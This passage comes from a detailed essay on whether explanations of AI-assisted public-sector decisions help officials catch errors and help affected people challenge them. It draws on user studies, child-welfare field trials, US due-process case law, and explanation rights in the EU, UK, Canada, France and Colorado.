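*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of single AI recommendations with 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the U.S. law school admission test. Earlier studies had often used an AI system much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow it improved their results. Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI and people were about equally accurate,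 which left room for each to correct the other's mistakes.

On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. When they also saw an explanation that highlighted the most influential words, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people with an explanation did better when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were easy to spot.

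The team also tried an adaptive version, which also argued for the alternative answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with these low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they worked, about 9% said they used the explanations to skim the text faster, and 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. A caseworker with a long queue would have a stronger reason to skim.

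More recent trials have found similar effects:

- In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people answered a question and could then switch to the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, people without AI experience who saw a text explanation switched 73.3% of the time. For people with AI experience, bar charts were the most misleading format, with 59.0% switching.
- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) covers about 6,400 decisions. People followed the AI's prediction more often when a language model explained it in neutral terms than when they saw only the prediction. This effect faded when the explanation became extremely persuasive.
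- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The third result resembles the calculation for the housing official, where better average accuracy did not mean that she caught more errors.

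One trial offers some support for a different kind of explanation. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 online participants made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with AI recommendations plus information about bias in those recommendations. The added information made decisions fairer. It concerned a specific defect, so it gave people a reason to doubt particular recommendations. However, the researchers generated the bias information with random numbers, and a parole board would first need a way to measure bias in a real case.

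### What happens when the person knows more than the model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither receiving an explanation nor seeing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the second comparison.

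It mattered much more whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people were 81% accurate at classifying birds, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. For identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

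The participants in most of these trials were not real officials. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Bansal recruited theirs through an online labor market. The meta-analysis did include some experiments with doctors, and the type of participant made no significant difference to the average. But results varied so widely between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. A benefits caseworker knows the rules, can telephone an employer and may have met the claimant. If she has time to use these advantages, they could put her in the same position as the people classifying birds. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) makes the related criticism that most research on human-AI interaction consists of isolated laboratory or online trials, while organizational pressure, time limits and scarce resources shape a real agency's decisions.

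### Child-welfare workers who overrode faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study such decisions at a real agency. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk that the child would enter foster care was high enough, an investigation was "mandatory", and workers could refuse it only with a supervisor's approval. But database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so some displayed scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

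Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After these investigations, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

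The tool displayed only a score, with no explanation and none of the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the workers succeeded partly because they could hear the allegation and look up the correct records themselves. The workers also had experience deciding without a score and the authority to disagree with one. The researchers note that an explanation might have revealed the false zeros but might also have discouraged workers from looking at the original data.

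These findings do not show that workers noticed the faulty scores. A worker who hears an alarming account of a child's injuries may send an investigator regardless of the score. That still protects the child, but it depends on information the model lacks. A caseworker who sees only the records the model used would not have that information. It is also unclear whether new staff, who have never worked without the tool, would do as well.

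A randomized trial in Colorado provides stronger evidence about results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 children whose families came to the attention of a county agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also consult a risk score from 1 to 20. The teams knew which inputs the model used, but nobody explained why a particular score was high or low. Using the tool was voluntary, and the teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

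Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with scores, although the agency investigated no more families overall. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is small and just statistically significant. The workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their meeting notes suggest that the score, which summarized family history, let them concentrate on recent changes in the family and on the current allegation, which the model had no access to.

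The agency had also trained workers with examples of where the score could mislead them. A child with no history may get a low score even when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate. Workers received no explanation of individual scores, but they knew the inputs and could check the records. The trial had no group that received explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations would have added anything. The county was also wealthier than average and 92% white, so the results are less certain for other places.

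### Was a human in control?

Showing an official an explanation before she signs is weak evidence that she controlled the decision. In the experiments, explanations often made people more likely to accept a recommendation, even a wrong one, while the Colorado and Allegheny workers exercised real judgment without explanations. In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system had not simply shaped. Crick (2026), a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

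Officials need time to act on an explanation. A caseworker with 60 flagged claims to clear in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If it takes 20 minutes to confirm that a tax record belongs to the right person, she doesn't have time to check it, even when a perfect explanation shows that she should. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban therefore want agencies to increase staff as caseloads and automated decisions grow, and to avoid rewarding speed. When an agency cannot review results promptly, they suggest it consider presuming in the applicant's favor.

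An agency may also limit staff's authority, letting them adjust a system's result only by a set margin instead of replacing it completely. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban ask agencies to state which they allow. They report that even hearing officers, whose job is to review decisions independently, often defer to the algorithm, or have no other criteria to apply because the algorithm has replaced the earlier criteria. Training also matters, and M-25-21 requires it for operators of high-impact systems, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that nobody yet knows what effective training looks like.

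The field studies show that people can use a score well without an explanation of it, and the laboratory studies show that an explanation alone often fails to help. Workload, training and authority may matter more, but none of these studies compared the effect of changing workload or authority with the effect of an explanation. An explanation might still help a caseworker who has time to check the record it refers to.

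An agency can test whether officials control decisions by adding files with known errors to their normal work, with safeguards so that no real claimant is affected. Officials who correct 30 of 40 planted errors are doing more than approving what the system recommends, but if they correct only 4, the agency should not call their signatures independent review, whatever the screen displayed. The ordinary override rate is harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that officials have stopped checking. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend investigating any sudden fall in that rate. Planted errors would help the agency find the cause. By giving the explanation to only half the staff, it could also find out whether the explanation helps them catch mistakes.

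## What explanation does the law give the person affected?

When an official misses a mistake, the affected person may be the only one who can still catch it. A claimant whose payments stopped because of a false tax record knows what she earned last year. To use that knowledge, she needs to know what the agency decided and which facts it relied on, see the record, and reach someone with the power to correct it.

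A letter that reads "We have suspended your payments after a review of your circumstances" tells the recipient only the outcome. She can appeal, but she has to guess what to disprove. If the letter adds that tax records show $9,000 of income she did not report, she can ask for the record and discover that it belongs to someone else. Most legal disputes about explanations concern how much of this detail an agency must give.

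### How American courts weigh the need for an explanation

The U.S. Constitution forbids federal, state and local governments from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. A benefit counts as property if the law entitles everyone who meets its conditions to receive it. An agency that cuts such a benefit must give the recipient notice and a fair chance to respond. This duty depends on what the person loses, not on the technology used, so it covers AI-assisted decisions as well as solely automated ones. It still applies even though OMB dropped individual AI notices from M-25-21.

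The Supreme Court set the modern test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability payments and argued that the agency owed him a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would take it away by mistake, and the probable value of other safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

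Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a full hearing later. But the agency already told recipients why it proposed to stop their payments, summarized the evidence and let them see the file. The Court relied on those steps when it found the procedure fair, so the ruling gives little support to an agency that omits them.

A rough calculation shows how the test might apply to the housing agency. Suppose it wrongly suspends 1,500 households a year, and naming the disputed record in the letter would let 500 of them restore their payments a month sooner. At $800 a month each, those 500 households would avoid going without a total of $400,000. The name of the record is already in the software, so printing it costs very little. Judges don't usually put numbers on the factors, but the test requires this comparison.

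The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, also requires explanations. An agency that denies a written application must briefly state its grounds, even if it used complicated software to decide, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the reason is obvious from the denial.

### Idaho's disability budgets

The most detailed American ruling on what such a notice must contain concerns a simple formula. Idaho's Medicaid program for adults with developmental disabilities, which had about 3,600 participants, sets a yearly budget for each person's care at home or in the community. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, participants alleged that the state had cut budgets by as much as 42% without explanation and had described its methods as secrets (ACLU of Idaho, *Class Action Complaint*).

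The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the US District Court for the District of Idaho describes how the budget tool worked. An assessor visited the participant, recorded their needs on a six-page form and entered them into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One plaintiff's budget started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation.

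This model was interpretable, and the state attached a copy of the calculation to its notices, but the court rejected three versions of the notice. In 2014, Judge B. Lynn Winmill wrote that the notice "does not explain which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget", according to The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld his decision on an earlier notice. The Medicaid Act itself requires a notice to contain the reasons for the intended action, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a summary of the appeal.

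A participant could see how this year's budget added up, but to challenge a cut he needed to know what had changed since last year and why. The third notice came closer to providing this, with a box the assessor could tick to show that she had "observed or verified" a change. That might be enough if she had watched the participant dress himself. But assessors often relied on documents or other people's comments, and they could tick the same box without naming the source, so the participant would not know whose account to dispute. Winmill suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a required explanation for verifying. Both sides accepted that the notice did not have to attach the evidence.

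Better notices would not have corrected the budgets. The state started with 3,512 participant records when it built the tool, but could use only 733 because so many contained errors or gaps. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, though they had never checked how many budgets were insufficient. Human reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered before the state abolished that system. Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their property, and he ordered the state to work with their lawyers to improve it and test it regularly.

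He also faulted the appeal process. Managers could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the agency had defined that phrase, and managers did not give reasons when they refused. The court required written standards and reasons, and told the agency to obtain a commitment from a suitable representative for each participant before confirming a cut. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and Winmill wrote that "notice and an explanation will mean little" to a disabled person who must appeal alone.

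The dispute over evidence is most relevant to AI vendors. A participant's budget depended partly on a score from a copyrighted assessment booklet, and a few points could change the budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher feared losing sales and argued that secrecy stopped people from preparing answers. Applying the *Mathews* factors, Winmill found that the risk of error outweighed these concerns. He told the state to let participants present the relevant pages on appeal, and suggested issuing a protective order and limiting access to the necessary parts.

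The ruling shows that due process can require reasons, evidence, help and a working tool, but enforcement has been slow. The parties settled the case in 2016. The ACLU of Idaho's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, reports that the state has still not introduced a fair new system and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

### Secret teacher scores and sentencing scores

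Idaho's formula was open to inspection during the lawsuit. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), however, a federal court in Texas considered a scoring method that teachers could not check, because the software company SAS treated its algorithms and source code as trade secrets. The school district used the software to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and a teacher could lose her job over a low score.

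The court noted that a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could produce a wrong score, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. Correcting a score was also difficult, because the district would have had to rerun the analysis for all its teachers, which might have changed other people's results. The court rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but let their procedural due process claim go to trial. It reasoned that if a public agency bases such important decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district might therefore have to stop using the scores, even though SAS could keep its secrets.

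The district settled the case later that year, before a verdict, and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The decision is therefore a weaker precedent than people sometimes suggest, but it rightly puts pressure on the agency, which chooses its vendor and can ask for verifiable scores before it signs the contract.

A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence, which the judge imposed after consulting his score from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. The company that owned COMPAS did not disclose how it weighed the inputs. The court held that this did not violate Loomis's right to due process, because he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind his score, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

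Under the court's conditions, a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must include a warning to judges that the method is proprietary, that the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it overstates the risk posed by minority defendants.

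Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, similarly reads *Loomis* as tolerating secrecy when the decision has a separate rationale. In Houston, by contrast, the score itself could decide whether a teacher kept their job. But checking the inputs would not have shown Loomis whether the tool gave one of them too much weight, and independent reasons do not prove that the score had no influence. A judge who is warned that a score may be biased also does not know how far to discount it. On the reasoning in *Loomis*, an American agency can probably withhold more of the model if it keeps an official's reasons separate from the score, but should expect to disclose more if it lets the score decide.

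### The European right to an explanation

European law comes closer to giving people a right to an explanation of the calculation itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to public agencies as well as companies, although separate rules cover police and criminal justice data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A national law may authorize an agency to make such decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards. Under Article 15(1)(h), the affected person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

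Scholars argued for years about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of a decision made about them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the main question on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, and another court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

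According to the press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organization has to explain the method it "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to see which of her details were used in the decision and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation.

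For the suspended housing claim, a suitable letter might tell the claimant that the agency compared the income on her claim with a named tax record, found a mismatch, and also used her change of address. It would add that she scored 90, that payments stop at 60, and that she would have scored 20 without the mismatch or 40 without the move. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Helbing points out in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* that the person must also be able to verify that the data are accurate. The counterfactuals alone would not let her do that, so the name of the tax record is as important as the two alternative scores.

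The ruling appears to go further than some national courts had. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian administrative court had accepted general information about how much each factor counts across all cases. That information might show that income matters most on average, even if a recent move was the deciding factor in one person's claim. A description of what an agency "actually applied" to that person's data has to cover their particular case.

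If an organization believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that exclude access as a general rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An agency therefore cannot refuse an explanation just by saying that its vendor's model is confidential. But an overworked regulator may take a long time to decide, and a claimant without an income cannot easily wait.

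Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, makes that criticism and a more basic one. He argues that the ruling lets organizations choose and write their own explanations while withholding mathematical details that an independent expert could use to check them. He thinks this leaves people with a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one, and that a pleasant but uninformative letter could calm them without helping them contest the decision.

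His first point is persuasive. In Idaho, the participants' lawyers discovered the missing records and the lack of testing by investigating the budget tool, and the court called that work "crucial" to their success. A plain-language letter would not have revealed those faults. His claim about accuracy seems too strong, because an organization that describes a procedure it did not apply has not met the Court's standard. But the claimant will rarely be able to prove that the description is false. The Court held that an algorithm alone is an insufficient explanation, but it did not hold that nobody should ever see the algorithm.

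### Does a human signature remove the right?

The GDPR right is strongest for solely automated decisions, so an agency might try to avoid it by having an official sign each suspension. The Court of Justice limited that strategy in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. It held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract.

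By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply if a housing official nearly always suspends payments when the score reaches 60. It probably does not apply if the official uses the score only to choose which files to open, and then investigates each one. *SCHUFA* involved two separate companies, so an agency could argue that the ruling does not cover a score it produces for its own staff. That would be an odd result, because the claimant is equally affected whoever calculated the score.

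Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers AI-assisted decisions more directly. It entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies when an organization bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

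That wording covers what the official did with the score, which an explanation of the score itself leaves out. For this reason, *Déjà vu?*, a legal comparison of the two rights, concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR. The AI Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, and BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization, describes them as "primarily based" on high-risk AI. An agency could therefore still dispute whether the right applies when a score merely influenced an official.

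Besides benefits, Annex III covers many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Ordinary tax administration is mostly outside it, so if an AI system selects someone's tax return for audit, that person would usually have to rely on the GDPR or national law. EU or national law may create exceptions to Article 86, and the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

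Article 86's start date is not entirely clear. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a later chapter than those duties, on enforcement and remedies, which suggests that the original date still holds. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. An agency could argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can invoke the right.

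The first reading fits the structure of the Act better and adds little to the duties of an agency that already has to give reasons. The second avoids giving people a right that depends on a category not yet in force. Until a court or the legislature settles the point, a claimant would be wise to cite the GDPR and national law alongside Article 86, and an agency would be wise to answer without relying on the delay.

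### Duties in Britain, Canada, France and Colorado

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's approach since Brexit. Under rules in force since February 5, 2026, organizations may fully automate most decisions that significantly affect a person, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In return, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires them to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

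The phrase "information about" a decision is vague, and Article 22C does not mention reasons. People can still separately ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, and British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, although it does not bind them. The exception for meaningful human involvement is a more serious gap, because a claimant may have to find out how carefully an official considered her file before she knows whether Article 22C protects her.

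Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids that problem because it covers federal systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. It requires a meaningful explanation of how and why the department made the decision. The explanation must describe, in plain language, the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria, the output and how to interpret it, and the justification for the decision, including the principal factors. The directive therefore requires both an account of the model and a legal statement of reasons.

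How the department delivers the explanation depends on an impact assessment with four levels. At the lowest level, it can publish a general explanation of common results, for example on a web page. At the next, it must explain a denial if the person asks. At the two highest levels, it must send the explanation with the denial. *SCITUS*, a guide to Canadian AI rules (Etemad, 2026), reports that systems that predate June 24, 2025 had until June 24, 2026 to comply with the latest version of the directive. The directive is internal government policy, so a breach does not in itself give the claimant a right to sue. But she can ask a court to review whether the decision and its reasons were reasonable.

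France has the most specific duty. When an agency makes an individual decision on the basis of an algorithm, the decision must say so. If the person asks, the agency must explain in intelligible form:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it processed and their sources;
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to that person;
- the operations it carried out.

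The third item is close to the points table for the housing claim. A French agency that uses a complex model would have trouble supplying it, since a post hoc attribution is not the same as the weights the model used. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council held that an agency making solely automated decisions must control its algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it was applied to the person, and may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control. An agency that cannot explain its algorithm this way has to involve an official in the decision or use a simpler algorithm.

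The French duty to explain does not cover secrets that the law protects, including information whose release would hamper the detection of offenses. A fraud department would be the most likely to invoke this exception, although its scores can cause some of the greatest harm. The exception makes sense for a threshold that fraudsters could exploit, but much less for the name of a tax record that the agency has already used against someone.

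Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, replacing the state's 2024 AI law. The 2024 law called for a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how the AI contributed and what data it used. It covered decisions about essential government services, but it placed its duties on a "person doing business" in the state, which does not clearly describe a benefits agency. Someone dealing with a Colorado agency cannot safely rely on the new law unless its definitions plainly include public bodies. The constitutional right to due process applies to the agency either way.

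| | What triggers the duty | What the agency must explain | Are AI-assisted decisions covered? | What can excuse the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. due process | Loss of a protected liberty or property interest | Reasons specific enough to answer, and often the evidence | Yes | A burden that outweighs the benefit of more procedure |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects, and a request | The procedure actually applied, which data it used and how | Only if the decision draws strongly on the output | A regulator's or court's balancing of secrets; proportionate limits in national law, for instance for taxation or social security |
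| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, with significant adverse effects, and a request | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes | Exceptions in EU or national law |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant, solely automated decision | Information about the decision | No, if human involvement is meaningful | Exemptions in data protection law |
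| Canada's directive | A federal decision that a system makes or assists | The system's role, data, criteria and output, and the justification | Yes | At lower impact levels, a general explanation or one on request is enough |
| French administrative code | An individual decision based on an algorithm; details on request | The algorithm's contribution, the data, the weights applied and the operations | Yes | Secrets that the law protects |

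None of these rules excuses an agency just because its model is too complex to explain. The *Mathews* test weighs cost against the risk of error, and an opaque model may well increase that risk. In this respect H.R. 7532, with its phrase "to the extent practicable", would have been more lenient than the law that already applies to many decisions. If an agency in one of these jurisdictions finds a technical explanation impracticable, it still has to give whatever reasons, data or evidence the law separately requires.

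### Are technical explanations a "regulatory fiction"?

An agency could technically meet several of these duties by sending the claimant a printout of SHAP values. Górski, who writes about private credit scoring in the EU, calls such compliance a "regulatory fiction", meaning that it formally satisfies transparency rules but has no real effect. He argues that it is not enough to tell a rejected customer that the bank used AI, and that giving her formulas and weights adds detail without connecting it to her situation.

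Part of his evidence comes from studies in which people outside machine learning saw the output of explanation methods. Lawyers, who work with facts, evidence and arguments, were unsure what to make of passages of text in which the words that had most influenced the model were marked. The studies involved professionals reading legal texts, so they are only indirect evidence about benefit claimants. But if the format confuses lawyers, an agency has little reason to expect it to help people understand why their claims were refused.

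Górski wants organizations to give a justification instead. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe the firing of her neurons or her mood. He also compares a scoring system to an expert witness. A court may find the expert convincing, but it cannot justify its ruling just by saying that the expert reached that conclusion.

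The law already largely requires this of public agencies. The Idaho court wanted to know what the assessor had relied on when she lowered a score, and did not ask for more mathematics. Article 86 refers to the main elements of the decision, and the Canadian directive refers to its justification. The criticism therefore applies more to agencies and companies that treat a technical printout as compliance than to the laws themselves. Górski's approach also suits language models, because an official who has checked the file can justify a refusal even when nobody can explain the model's recommendation.

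An agency's reasons for a decision may be sound and still omit why it singled someone out. Górski himself cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk scores contributed to discriminatory treatment of families. Suppose a model sends foreign-born parents' files to investigators more often than others, and an investigator finds a missing signature in one of them. In its letter to the parent, the agency can correctly cite the missing signature and the rule that requires it, but the parent will not learn from the letter that someone born in the country, with the same signature missing, was never investigated.

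In that case, a justification would give the reasons courts usually require, but the parent would need information about the model to suspect discrimination. The GDPR ruling and the French code help here because they also require the agency to disclose which personal data it used. If the parent learns that her place of birth was an input, she can challenge its use, even if she never sees a formula. The two kinds of account address different complaints, so an agency that uses a score to select people for investigation should give both unless disclosure would actually help people evade the law.

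Some scholars doubt that a good explanation is enough for a person to challenge a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people should also have access to the underlying evidence during internal appeals, before a dispute reaches court. In its example, a lender rejects an applicant for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio", and she understands the reason but cannot check whether it is true. The paper claims to identify where challenges fail, but not to prove that access would make them succeed.

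The Idaho booklet supports the argument. Participants could see their scores and the answers behind them, but could not show a hearing officer where the assessor had gone wrong. The housing claimant would face the same obstacle if the agency named the tax record but refused to give her a copy. She could say the income was not hers, but the official would have only her word against a government database. With a copy, she could point to another person's date of birth or employer, and the official could correct the error without knowing how the model works.

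## Do explanations help people understand and challenge decisions?

To get a false tax record corrected, a claimant has to understand the agency's letter, notice that the income is not hers, and persuade someone to change the decision. She will also judge whether the agency treated her fairly. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another, even though one can occur without the other. A claimant might find a courteous letter fair without understanding it. She might understand that an income mismatch raised her score without realizing that the record belongs to someone else, or realize it too late to appeal.

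Most research on explanations does not examine whether they help people appeal decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies of explanations, describes an earlier review that grouped the effects of explanations into trust, transparency, usability, understandability and fairness. Those categories do not include getting a wrong decision reversed.

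### Explanations and the sense of fairness

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in the UK about invented decisions by private organizations, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. Every decision went against the person in the story. The researchers compared four styles of explanation:

- **Input influence:** how much each input counted for or against the person, as in an attribution.
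- **Sensitivity:** how far each input would have to change to alter the result, as in a counterfactual.
- **Case-based:** the most similar past case, and how it turned out.
- **Demographic:** statistics on outcomes for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

In one online experiment, 325 people each saw 12 cases, with either one style of explanation throughout or none. They rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and used appropriate factors, and whether the person in the case deserved the outcome. The style made no significant difference to most ratings. But when 65 people in another experiment saw all four styles applied to the same person's case, case-based explanations made the process seem less fair and the factors less appropriate, especially compared with sensitivity explanations.

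The first experiment is probably the better guide for government, because someone who gets one letter from one agency has nothing to compare it with. But Binns and colleagues suggest that participants in that experiment may have stopped paying attention to the explanation style because they saw the same one 12 times, which could have hidden a real effect.

Interviews with 19 other people help explain the ratings. One interviewee liked a sensitivity explanation because it gave the rejected applicant alternatives. Another complained that a statistic about women's frozen accounts offered "no information you can do anything with". Some objected to judging a person by what similar people had done, an objection that better wording would not remove.

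Participants who felt they understood a decision were more likely to think the process was fair, with a correlation of 0.40. But the researchers did not test whether participants had understood correctly, and the explanations did not come from a real model.

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) studied government decisions, again with hypothetical scenarios, one about a refused visa and the other about suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm raised trust more than making it accessible did, and some of the effect carried over to trust in the human decision-maker. The effects were not consistent across the two scenarios. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in an entry under the same title, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Fang and colleagues in 2025, and records the outcome as mixed. Explanations raised trust again, but access to the algorithm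 also mattered.

The largest of these experiments came closer to a real public service. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations, on representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people. In the first sample, explaining the procedure, the rationale or both increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

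An uninformative letter might reassure a claimant as effectively as a useful one. That would help an agency that wants the public's trust, but it could be bad for a claimant whose payments stopped by mistake.

### Do people understand what they read?

A survey asking claimants whether they understood their letters would be a poor test of their understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with the part the AI had supposedly used highlighted in each. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more graphs.

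When the highlighting was fully correct, participants predicted 69% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When only 70% or 55% of the highlighting matched what the AI had used, they predicted 54% and 53%. Yet 40% and 37% of those two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct highlighting. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were somewhat related to their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct.

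Even with correct highlighting, many participants learned little. Only 23 of the 51 who saw it predicted at least 80% of the answers, and only 12 of those 23 could name the feature that the AI used. The task was abstract so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A benefit claimant knows her own income and address, so she may do better than these participants.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Their 316 online participants read about hypothetical applicants for a higher credit card limit, each scored by a neural network. Some saw a SHAP attribution for each applicant. They then answered questions about new applicants and could reply that they "cannot tell from this explanation". That was the right reply to six of the ten questions, such as one asking what the applicant could change to reach a score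 of 50.

Some participants had first practiced with a chatbot, but nobody had it during the test. One version of the chatbot explained why the attribution could not answer a question, and a fuller version also gave a different explanation that could.

| Preparation | Correct when the attribution held the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution and a short note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
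| Chatbot that explained the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also gave another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

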